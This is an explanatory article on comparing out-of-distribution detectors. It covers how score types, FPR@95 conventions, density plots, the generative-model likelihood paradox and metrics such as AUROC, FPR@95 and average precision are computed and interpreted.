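# Comparing out-of-distribution detectors by how well their scores separate familiar data from outliers

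## What an outlier detector does and what a comparison measures

An out-of-distribution detector works alongside a trained model and gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is. Developers want this score because the model gives an answer for any input, however unfamiliar. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, and its confidence may be high. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this can happen if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

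A working detector gives the airplane a higher score than ordinary cats and dogs, so that the surrounding system can withhold the label or pass the picture to a person. Dozens of detectors now exist, and researchers generally compare them by scoring a set of familiar inputs and a set of outliers, then measuring how far apart the two sets of scores lie. The result depends on definitions and conventions that differ from paper to paper.

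### Familiar data, outliers and kinds of shift

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind the model learned from. Tests use held-out examples of that kind. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or outliers, come from a different source or class. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and gave one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if some region holds nearly all of its probability but almost none of the training distribution's. Their example is a photograph of a car compared with a dataset of animals.

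Inputs can depart from the training data in two ways. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, which changes both P(Y) and P(X). Under covariate shift, only P(X) changes, because the classes stay the same but look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example of covariate shift in which a model trained on daytime pictures runs at night. If bicycles appear and the model has no bicycle class, the shift is semantic. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can show either or both.

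Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on the job. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry picture of a dog as ID because a good classifier should still recognise the dog, and one version of their benchmark adds such altered pictures to the familiar data. A factory inspection system, however, should flag a scratch on a known product, because finding such defects is its purpose. A detector that reacts strongly to blur would therefore do badly on that version of the benchmark, though it might do well in the factory. Most comparisons of image detectors are about semantic shift.

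Near outliers resemble the training classes, and far outliers plainly do not. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use pictures of other objects as near outliers, and digits, textures and scenes as far ones. The definitions vary, however. In the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near outliers differ from the training data only in what they depict (semantic shift), while far outliers also differ obviously in style. For ImageNet, a much larger photo collection whose usual benchmark version has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues could not divide the outlier sets cleanly by meaning, so they sorted them by how difficult they were for existing detectors. "Near" there means little more than "difficult for the detectors of 2023", so detectors do poorly on near outliers partly because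 those sets were chosen for their difficulty.

Neighbouring fields use other names for similar work. Yang and colleagues treat open-set recognition as the same problem as OOD detection for classifiers, with correct classification of the known classes as part of the task. They reserve "outlier detection" for finding unusual items in a collection that is available all at once, with no separate training stage. Papers on detectors often use "outlier" more loosely to mean any OOD input, which is harmless as long as the training stage is clear.

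### Four scores

Detectors differ mainly in which of the model's internal numbers they turn into a score. A neural classifier first converts an input into a long list of numbers, called a feature vector, and then uses it to compute one number per class, called a logit. It predicts the class with the largest logit. Some detectors compute their score from the logits and others from the feature vector.

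Many papers give familiar inputs higher scores than outliers, while Zhang and colleagues do the reverse. Multiplying the scores by −1 converts one convention to the other without losing information. From here on, a higher score means a more outlying input.

The oldest of the four is the maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them with its sign reversed:

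$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = -\max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which keeps only the denominator (their general formula has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here):

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

A three-class example shows how the largest softmax probability and the energy differ. Input A has logits 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 413.5. The largest softmax probability is 403.4/413.5 = 0.976, and the energy is −log 413.5 = −6.02. Each of input B's logits is 3 lower than input A's, and input C's two largest logits are equal.

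| Input | Logits | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 1 | −0.976 | −6.02 |
| B | 3, −1, −2 | −0.976 | −3.02 |
| C | 6, 6, 1 | −0.498 | −6.70 |

Subtracting 3 from every logit divides every exponential by the same factor, so A and B get the same softmax score. Their energy scores differ, and the energy score ranks B as the most outlying of the three. The softmax score ranks C as the most outlying, while the energy score ranks it as the most familiar. C could be an ordinary photograph of a cat and a dog, or something new that resembles both. The arithmetic doesn't show which score is better, so people run tests.

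Liu and colleagues give a real example in which the difference helps. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a house-number image from SVHN, a dataset of street-view digits, had top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. This single pair illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how often it helps.

The other two scores work on the feature vector $z$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class, which is ordinary squared distance rescaled so that a step counts for less in directions where the training features vary a lot:

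$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = \min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

This assumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on the features of their own network and found that the classes failed it. Their alternative assumes no shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1, stores those of the training set, and takes the distance from the new input to its k-th closest stored neighbour $z_{(k)}$:

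$$s_{\text{neighbour}}(x) = \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - z_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

For CIFAR-10 they set k to 50.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) presents a fifth detector, ODIN. It divides the logits by a constant, changes the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the maximum softmax probability, and uses the resulting maximum probability as the score.

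A detector's name does not fully specify it. "Mahalanobis" in a results table could mean Lee and colleagues' plain score or their version that adds a similar nudge and combines distances from several layers of the network. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and SVHN as the outliers, the plain version caught 54.51% of the outliers at a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images, and the version with both additions caught 96.42%.

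### The standard test

The test begins with the fit set, the ID examples from which the detector learns what is familiar. The Mahalanobis score requires computing the class means and the covariance from this set, and the nearest-neighbour score requires storing its features. The softmax and energy scores need only the trained classifier. The tester then scores ID examples that were not used to train the classifier or fit the detector. Reusing training images would make the detector look better than it is, most obviously with the nearest-neighbour score, because a stored image is at distance zero from itself. Next the tester scores the outlier set. The comparison uses only the two resulting lists of scores.

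Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the test this form. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with making the field easy to enter by reusing one existing dataset as the outliers for a model trained on another. They compared CIFAR-10 test images with photographs of scenes, handwritten digits with typeface letters, and film reviews with product reviews. They summarised each comparison with the AUROC, the probability that a random outlier scores above a random ID input, which is 50% for a useless detector. The AUROC was 95% for the scenes and 85% for the typeface letters.

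The digit classifier's average top probability on those typeface letters was 92%, but the detector still reached 85% because the real digits mostly scored even higher. The test only compares scores with each other, so it would be wrong to read the 92% as a degree of belief and conclude that the detector had failed.

The format has hardly changed since Hendrycks and Gimpel compared lists of scores. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) did the same with 21 detectors, including the four above, on 48,365 ID images and 655 outliers. Sun and colleagues' comparison on a single CIFAR-10 network shows a typical result. The figures are the percentages of outliers classified as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the ID images, so lower is better.

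| Score | SVHN (house numbers) | Places365 (scenes) | Average of five outlier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.66 | 62.46 | 57.67 |
| Energy | 54.41 | 42.77 | 38.02 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.24 | 83.50 | 37.94 |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.97 | 47.84 | 29.15 |

The classifier and the ID images are the same in every row, so the differences come from the scores and their settings. The nearest-neighbour score has the best average. The Mahalanobis score is the best of the four on house numbers and the worst on scenes, a difference that its average of 37.94 does not show.

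### Which class is "positive"

Sun and colleagues call the quantity in that table FPR95 (also written FPR@95), the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The name comes from general statistics, where a test looks for "positive" cases, so its meaning depends on which cases count as positive. The papers by Sun, Liang, Lee, Liu and Rozumnyi and their respective colleagues all treat ID inputs as positive. A true positive is then an ID input that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an outlier that it accepts.

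In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) treat outliers as the positive class. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the threshold catches 95% of the outliers. This FPR95 and the one that treats ID inputs as positive are both percentages where lower is better, so readers can't tell from the numbers in a results table which one was used.

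An invented example with 100 ID inputs and 100 outliers shows how far apart they can be.

| Detector score | ID inputs | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 90 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |

To accept 95 of the ID inputs, the threshold must lie between 4 and 5. Ten outliers score below it, so the FPR@95 is 10% with ID as positive. To catch 95 of the outliers, the threshold must drop to between 2 and 3. Thirty ID inputs then score above it, so the same detector on the same data has an FPR@95 of 30% with outliers as positive.

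In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund found this mismatch across the literature, including in papers that never state which class they count as positive. They count outliers as positive, so they report the quantity in Sun and colleagues' table as a false *negative* rate. The AUROC doesn't have this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged. From here on, FPR@95 means the share of outliers accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

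### Ranking, thresholds and errors in use

"Which detector is better?" can mean at least three things, and the standard test does not answer them all equally well.

One detector can be better than another at ranking inputs, meaning that it places outliers above familiar inputs more often, which the AUROC measures. It can also be better at a threshold that someone could set in practice, and the two comparisons can favor different detectors on the same data. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier against pictures of textures, the softmax score had the higher AUROC, 88.50% against 85.22% for energy. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, however, energy accepted fewer textures, 52.79% against 59.28% for softmax. A user who needs to rank inputs, for instance to decide which ones a person should inspect first, has some reason to prefer the softmax score here,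 while a user who must accept or reject each picture at that threshold should prefer energy.

The remaining sense is whether the whole system makes fewer mistakes with the detector in place. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe the score as an input to deciding whether to discard the model's prediction. On that view, the two lists omit whether each prediction was correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled about 5% of its ID test images. Rejecting one of those images would prevent an error, but the standard test counts it as a false alarm because the image was familiar.

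## Plotting the score distributions

It helps to plot the two lists of scores before reducing them to a number. The usual figure puts both distributions on one axis to show how far they overlap. The plotting method affects the apparent overlap a good deal.

### Histograms and smoothed curves

A histogram divides the axis into bins of equal width and draws a bar for the scores in each bin. Because the two lists usually differ in length, plots often scale each set of bars to a total area of 1. A bar's height is then the share of scores in its bin divided by the bin's width, so a bin 0.01 wide that holds 90% of the scores gets a bar 90 units high. *Visualizing distributions of data*, a guide to the Python plotting library seaborn, notes that the vertical axis of such a plot has no direct interpretation. Bins that are too wide merge separate groups of scores, and bins that are too narrow make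 chance gaps look like structure. Scott's rule, a common default, sets the width to $3.49\,\sigma/n^{1/3}$ for $n$ scores with standard deviation $\sigma$.

A kernel density estimate (KDE) replaces the bars with a smooth curve. It places a small bump on each observed score $s_i$ and averages the bumps:

$$\hat f(s) = \frac{k_h(s-s_1) + k_h(s-s_2) + \dots + k_h(s-s_n)}{n}$$

The kernel $k_h$ is the shape of the bump, usually the Gaussian $k_h(u) = e^{-u^2/(2h^2)}/(h\sqrt{2\pi})$, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. Jiang, Han and Huang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection with Score Distribution Discrimination*, derive the formula by counting. They estimate the density at $s$ as the share of scores within $h$ of $s$, divided by $2h$. This is a KDE with a flat-topped bump, and replacing that bump with a Gaussian makes the curve smooth.

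*Construction Safety Risk Modeling and Simulation* (2016) describes a consensus among statisticians that the choice of kernel matters less than the bandwidth. The simplest bandwidth rule is $h = 1.06\,\sigma n^{-1/5}$, which is close to optimal when the scores follow a normal distribution. For 1,000 scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives 1.06 × 0.1/3.98, or about 0.027. Silverman's more cautious rule is $h = 0.9\min(\sigma, \text{IQR}/1.34)\,n^{-1/5}$, where IQR is the distance between the first and third quartiles.

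### Scores crowded at the end of a scale

A bandwidth of 0.027 would suit bell-shaped scores on this scale, but softmax probabilities are seldom bell-shaped because a trained classifier assigns most ID inputs a maximum probability close to 1. Published plots tend to show the maximum probability before the sign reversal, with ID inputs clustered near 1 on the right, and the following example does the same.

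Suppose 900 of 1,000 ID images have a maximum probability of 0.999 and the other 100 are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. The standard deviation is again about 0.1, so the 1.06 rule gives nearly the same bandwidth. Each of the 900 bumps now extends well past 1, the highest possible probability, and about 44% of the area under the curve lies there. The curve peaks at about 14, while a histogram with bins 0.01 wide would have a bar 90 high. Silverman's rule can't produce a curve at all, because both quartiles are 0.999, which makes the IQR and therefore the bandwidth zero.

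*Adaptive Density Estimation on Bounded Domains* (2018) proves that if the true density at an endpoint is above zero, the ordinary estimator stays biased there however much data is used. With a symmetric kernel, half of each bump centered at the endpoint falls outside the scale, so the curve there approaches half the correct height as data is added. *KDE demo*, a short online tutorial, points out that the finished curve does not clearly show a hard limit or a pile of equal values.

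One remedy is reflection, which folds the area beyond the limit $b$ back inside by plotting $\hat f(s) + \hat f(2b - s)$. In the example this removes the impossible probabilities and roughly doubles the peak's height, but it still spreads 900 nearly identical values over a visible width. It also forces the curve to be flat at the limit, whatever the data look like. A much smaller bandwidth, say 0.002, keeps the peak narrow, but the curve for the 100 scattered values starts to break up into separate bumps. Another option is a kernel that changes shape near the limits so that no bump crosses them. *A Fast, Closed-Form Bandwidth Selector for the Beta Kernel Density Estimator* (2026) gives a rule for choosing its bandwidth.

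For softmax probabilities, the most useful remedy is probably to convert them to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, before smoothing. Log-odds have no upper limit and spread out the scores crowded near 1. It is best to compute them from the logits, as the largest logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of the others, because a computer may round a probability very close to 1 up to exactly 1.

### What the drawing adds and hides

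Smoothing adds overlap even when the scores aren't near a limit. Suppose 1,000 ID scores lie evenly between 0.15 and 0.49 and 1,000 outlier scores lie evenly between 0.51 and 0.85. Every outlier scores above every ID input, so the AUROC is 100%. The 1.06 rule gives a bandwidth of 0.026, and the two smoothed curves cross at about a third of their full height. They share about 4% of their area, which an overlap coefficient computed from them would include. If one detector's plot uses a wider bandwidth than another's, some of the difference in overlap comes from the bandwidth.

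Scaling each curve to area 1 also hides how many scores each represents. In the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, with 48,365 ID images and 655 outliers, separately scaled curves would give each outlier about 74 times the weight of an ID image. If the curves were scaled together, the outliers would take up 1.3% of the total area. Separate scaling is better for comparing shapes, but it doesn't show how often a flagged input would be an outlier. Seaborn's `common_norm` setting switches between the two.

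The part of the ID curve that determines the threshold is often too low to see. In the softmax example, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images falls at a probability of 0.70. The curve there is 0.25 units high, under 2% of its peak, so on a plot ten centimetres tall it would be less than two millimetres high.

Finally, the apparent gap between the distributions depends on the scale. Taking a logarithm, or rescaling the scores in any other way that preserves their order, can make the plot look very different. It leaves the AUROC unchanged, and also the FPR@95, because the threshold moves with the scores. For example, maximum probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 have log-odds of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. On the probability axis, the distance from 0.99 to 0.999 is barely visible, at a tenth of the distance from 0.9 to 0.99. On the log-odds axis, the two distances are almost equal.

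### The softmax and energy plots

A much-cited comparison shows how this works with real scores. Liu and colleagues drew histograms of CIFAR-10 images and SVHN house numbers, scored by one classifier. On the softmax panel, whose axis runs from 0 to 1, both sets pile up at the high end. On the energy panel, whose axis runs from about 2.5 to 20 because they reversed the sign, both sets form smooth distributions. They concluded that energy makes the two sets more distinguishable. Their measures for the same pair, in percent, are less clear:

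| Measure | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| FPR@95 (lower is better) | 48.49 | 35.59 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 91.89 | 90.96 |

The two measures disagree here, as they did for the texture pictures, and only the FPR@95 matches the impression from the figure. So energy must accept more house numbers than softmax at some other thresholds, which would be hard to guess from the histograms.

The panels differ in both scale and the order of the images because the log of the maximum probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, which varies from image to image. If energy were only a rescaled softmax score, both rows would show equal values. Much of the visual improvement would probably remain if the first panel showed softmax log-odds, which rank the images exactly as the softmax score does.

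None of this refutes the case for energy, because the evidence is in the table of measures and the figure adds little to it. Liu and colleagues found that energy was better on both measures when averaged over six outlier sets, with an FPR@95 of 33.01% against 51.04% and an AUROC of 91.88% against 90.90%. The figure happens to show one of the two sets on which the AUROC fell.

Two further panels show the classifier after extra training on outliers, where the training settings partly determine the gap. The training method penalises ID images with energies above −23 and outliers with energies below −5, so it pushes the two groups 18 units apart. It achieved an AUROC of 99.41%, compared with 98.63% for Outlier Exposure, an earlier training method that works on the softmax probabilities. A reader couldn't infer the size of this improvement in ranking from the width of the gap.

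*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) uses the same histogram argument for text, to explain why energy beats softmax at detecting requests that fit none of a text assistant's categories. Again, the softmax scores of both groups concentrate at high values, and the energy scores look smoother. Without a softmax plot on a comparable scale, we can't tell whether energy ranks the requests better or just spreads the scores out more visibly.

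### What a summary number can hide

Plots are still worth drawing because different score distributions can have the same AUROC. For example, one detector might score half of the outliers above every ID input and give the other half scores distributed exactly like the ID scores. Its AUROC is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. A second detector also has an AUROC of 75% if its ID scores are normally distributed and its outlier scores follow the same distribution, shifted up by 0.95 standard deviations. The first detector's plot has two outlier humps, one of which coincides with the ID scores. A tester can look at the images in that hump and may find a whole kind of outlier that the detector misses.

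Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated nine detectors in three groups, with the AUROC equal within each group to four decimal places. In one group, every detector is perfect, but the width of the gap between ID and outlier scores varies. They would rather deploy a detector with a wide gap, since many thresholds would work. This preference seems reasonable if distances along the axis are meaningful, but an order-preserving rescaling can widen or close the gap, and they acknowledge that their proposed measure, the AUTC, is sensitive to such changes. The contrast is more convincing in the group with an AUROC of almost 85%, where one detector spreads its ID scores evenly over the whole range, so almost any threshold low enough to catch most outliers would reject many familiar inputs.

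A plot can also show that a detector is useful when its AUROC suggests otherwise. If all the outliers score in a narrow band at the middle of the ID range, about half of the ID scores lie on each side and the AUROC is about 50%. No single threshold separates the outliers from the ID inputs, but flagging every input in the band would catch all the outliers, along with the few ID inputs that score there.

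An AUROC far below 50% means that the order is reversed, with outliers usually scoring lower than familiar data. Jiang and colleagues note that the two score distributions can overlap very little in this case, so anyone who judges by overlap alone could miss the reversal.

### Generative models with the order reversed

The best-known reversal involves generative models, which learn the probability density of their training data. Inputs unlike that data should get a low density, or likelihood, so such a model seems to be an ideal detector. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, an invertible network that computes the likelihood exactly. They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so higher values mean less likely images.

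After training on CIFAR-10, the model averaged 3.464 bits per pixel value on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN. Over an image's 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave higher likelihood to house numbers it had never seen. A few extreme images could have distorted the averages, so the researchers drew histograms, which showed the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood. They found the same reversal with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. Averaging five separately trained models did not remove the reversal.

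Reversing the sign of the score would fix only this pair. A model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood, so the reversed score would fail for that model.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixel values have about the same average but vary less. Pulling pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets, as this explanation predicts.

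*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how the model can assign house numbers high likelihoods yet never generate them. The chance of generating something depends on density multiplied by volume. In the paper's illustration, one part of the density is a broad sheet and the other a thin line. If the line has 0.1% of the probability and is 10,000 times narrower than the sheet in one direction, the density at its centre is about ten times that at the sheet's centre, though only one sample in a thousand comes from the line. Simple images could occupy such a region. The paper also reports the reversal in diffusion models. Its detector accepts an input only if the input's likelihood is high and the data around it are estimated to vary in many directions.

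Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, report an AUROC below 10% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They build on a decomposition by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, in which $P$ is the ID distribution, $Q$ the outlier distribution and $p_\theta$ the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D(Q\Vert p_\theta) - D(P\Vert p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

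The left side is positive when ID data have the higher average log-likelihood. On the right, $D$ measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and the entropy $H$ measures how varied a distribution is. If the outliers are much less varied than the ID data, the entropy terms can outweigh the $D$ terms and give the outliers the higher average log-likelihood, even when the model fits its training data well. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding random noise to the house numbers. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, the AUROC rose to nearly 100%. The pictures still showed house numbers, so their earlier scores had depended mainly on their simplicity.

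Most proposed corrections compare the likelihood with something else. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) interprets several of them as likelihood ratios, which divide the ID likelihood by the likelihood under a stand-in for the outlier distribution. The stand-in may be a model of background statistics, a file-compression program or a model trained on images in general. Under this interpretation, using the raw likelihood amounts to assuming that outliers are spread uniformly over all possible inputs, but real photographs are not spread this way.

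Researchers have not settled on one cause of the reversal. *Resultant* (2024) calls the question unresolved and notes that image complexity can't explain failures where familiar and unfamiliar images are similarly complex. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the reversal as an open problem. A better model won't necessarily fix it, since detection improved steadily when Li and colleagues deliberately worsened the covariance matrix in a Gaussian model of the kind behind the Mahalanobis score.

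### Cumulative curves and a plotting procedure

A cumulative curve shows the share of scores at or below each value on the axis. It requires no bins or bandwidth, and it makes the thin tail easier to read. The height of the outlier curve at a threshold is the share of outliers that the detector would accept. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues plot this share together with the share of in-distribution (ID) inputs wrongly flagged, which is one minus the height of the ID curve.

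To compare detectors whose scores have different scales, one can replace each outlier's score with the percentage of ID scores below it and plot these percentages. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the plot if it preserves their order. If no scores are tied, the average percentage is the AUROC, and the share of outliers below 95% is the FPR@95. For the softmax and energy scores, the plot would show at which thresholds each detector accepts more house numbers than the other.

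A reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Turn all scores so that outliers should lie on the right, and label the axis.
2. Draw a histogram first and look for hard limits and piles of equal values. Where they appear, transform the scores or use reflection before smoothing.
3. Use the same bandwidth rule for every detector and name it. The bandwidths themselves will differ, because the scores have different scales.
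4. State the number of ID inputs and outliers, and whether each curve has its own area of 1.
5. Mark the threshold with a vertical line and say how it was chosen.
6. Add cumulative curves. For the tail, plot the share of ID scores above each value on a logarithmic axis. With 1,000 ID scores the smallest step is 0.1%, so the plot holds no information about rarer false alarms. A KDE is unsuitable here, because beyond the last score its shape is simply that of the kernel.

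## Computing AUROC and other measures of separation

A detector with a threshold flags every input that scores above that threshold. The hit rate is the share of outliers it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it flags. Gneiting and Vogel (2018) use these names in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, which avoids the question of which class is positive. Most measures of separation summarise how the two rates change together as the threshold moves.

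### The ROC curve from seven scores

Suppose a detector gives four ID inputs the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three outliers the scores 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Lowering the threshold one score at a time gives these rates:

| Lowest score flagged | Outliers flagged | ID inputs flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0.33 | 0 |
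| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate and joins the points with straight lines. Each newly flagged outlier moves the curve up by a third, and each ID input moves it right by a quarter. At a threshold of 0.3, an outlier and an ID input are flagged together, so the curve rises diagonally. Gneiting and Vogel justify the straight lines by noting that a user could reach any point on one by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends.

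A perfect detector's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top. If the scores are unrelated to whether an input is an outlier, both rates rise equally and the curve follows the diagonal.

The AUROC is the area under this curve. Between false-alarm rates of 0 and 0.25, the height is 2/3, which gives an area of 0.167. From 0.25 to 0.5, the height rises from 2/3 to 1, which adds 0.208. The rest of the curve has height 1 and adds 0.5, for a total of 0.875.

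### Why the area is a ranking probability

A grid divides the plot into 12 cells, with a column for each ID input and a row for each outlier. A cell lies under the curve if its outlier scores above its ID input, and the diagonal cuts the tied pair's cell in half. Counting cells is therefore the same as counting pairs. The outliers at 0.7 and 0.9 each score above all four ID inputs, and the outlier at 0.3 scores above two and ties with one. That makes 4 + 4 + 2.5 = 10.5 pairs out of 12, or 0.875 again.

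In general, for a random outlier score $S_{\text{out}}$ and a random ID score $S_{\text{ID}}$,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{out}} > S_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac12 P(S_{\text{out}} = S_{\text{ID}})$$

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, proves that for continuous scores the area under the ROC curve equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution (ID) example. The proof writes the area as $\int h(t)\, f_{\text{ID}}(t)\, dt$, where $h(t)$ is the hit rate at threshold $t$ and $f_{\text{ID}}$ is the density of the ID scores. This integral averages the share of outliers above each ID score, which gives the probability.

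Large test sets have too many pairs to count one by one, but we can get the same count from ranks. If we sort all seven scores and give tied scores their average rank, the outliers have ranks 3.5, 6 and 7, which sum to 16.5. Subtracting 6, the smallest possible sum of three ranks (1 + 2 + 3), leaves 10.5. This count is the Mann-Whitney U statistic.

How ties are counted matters when a detector gives many inputs the same score, as the softmax score can when a computer rounds probabilities to 1. In the example, the AUROC would be 10/12, or 0.833, if ties got no credit, and 0.917 if they got full credit. A detector that gave every input the same score would get an AUROC of 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second, but it gets 0.5 if ties count one half.

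The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all seven leaves it at 0.875. Rounding can change the AUROC by creating ties. Rounding to whole numbers turns the ID scores into 0, 0, 0 and 1 and the outlier scores into 0, 1 and 1, which lowers the AUROC to 8.5/12, or 0.708.

Sameni's integral also shows that the AUROC is the average hit rate when every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100% counts equally. Half the weight in this average goes to thresholds that flag more than half of all ID inputs, which few users would accept. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) similarly shows from the pooled scores that the AUROC gives equal weight to flagging the top 10% of all inputs, the top 20% and so on. Some researchers therefore compute a partial area, which covers only the false-alarm rates they would tolerate.

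### Measures taken at one threshold

FPR@95 uses a single point on the curve and equals one minus the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The example has only four ID inputs, so the threshold must accept all four to accept at least 95% of them. The detector then misses the outlier at 0.3, which gives an FPR@95 of 33%.

This makes FPR@95 sensitive to the highest ID scores. If the ID input at 0.6 had scored 0.8, the detector would also miss the outlier at 0.7, and FPR@95 would double to 67%. The AUROC would fall only from 0.875 to 0.792, because just one pair would change order.

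*MorphSNN* (2026) treats outliers as the positive class. Under that convention, the FPR95 of the original seven scores would be 50%, because catching all three outliers means flagging two of the four ID inputs.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of ID inputs accepted. In the example, its best value over all thresholds is 0.833, reached with a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7, which catches two of the three outliers and accepts every ID input. Some papers, such as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), report one minus this best value as the detection error. Ordinary accuracy depends on how many inputs of each kind the test contains. With 40 ID inputs and three outliers, a detector that flagged nothing would be 93% accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

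The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative score curves for familiar data and outliers. When outliers score higher, this gap equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the best threshold, which medical statisticians call the Youden index. On the ROC plot, it is the greatest height of the curve above the diagonal. The distance is 0.667 in the example. It equals twice the best balanced accuracy, minus one, so there is no need to report both. Both measures use a threshold chosen using the test outliers, which would not be available in deployment.

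### Precision and the ratio of outliers to ID inputs

None of these measures, apart from ordinary accuracy, changes systematically with the ratio of outliers to ID inputs, because each rate is a share within one group. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, mixes the two groups. If there are $r$ outliers for every ID input, then a threshold with hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $a$ has a precision of

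$$\text{precision} = \frac{r h}{r h + a}$$

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the hit rate. Average precision, a common estimate of the area under this curve, is the mean of the precisions at the thresholds that just catch each outlier. In the example, these precisions are 1, 1 and 3/5, so the average precision is 0.867.

Copying each ID input ten times leaves the ROC curve and the AUROC unchanged, but catching the last outlier now means flagging 20 ID inputs. Precision at that threshold falls to 3/23, and the average precision falls to 0.710. If ID inputs are the positive class instead, the same copying raises the average precision from 0.888 to 0.986. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call the two versions AUPR-out and AUPR-in.

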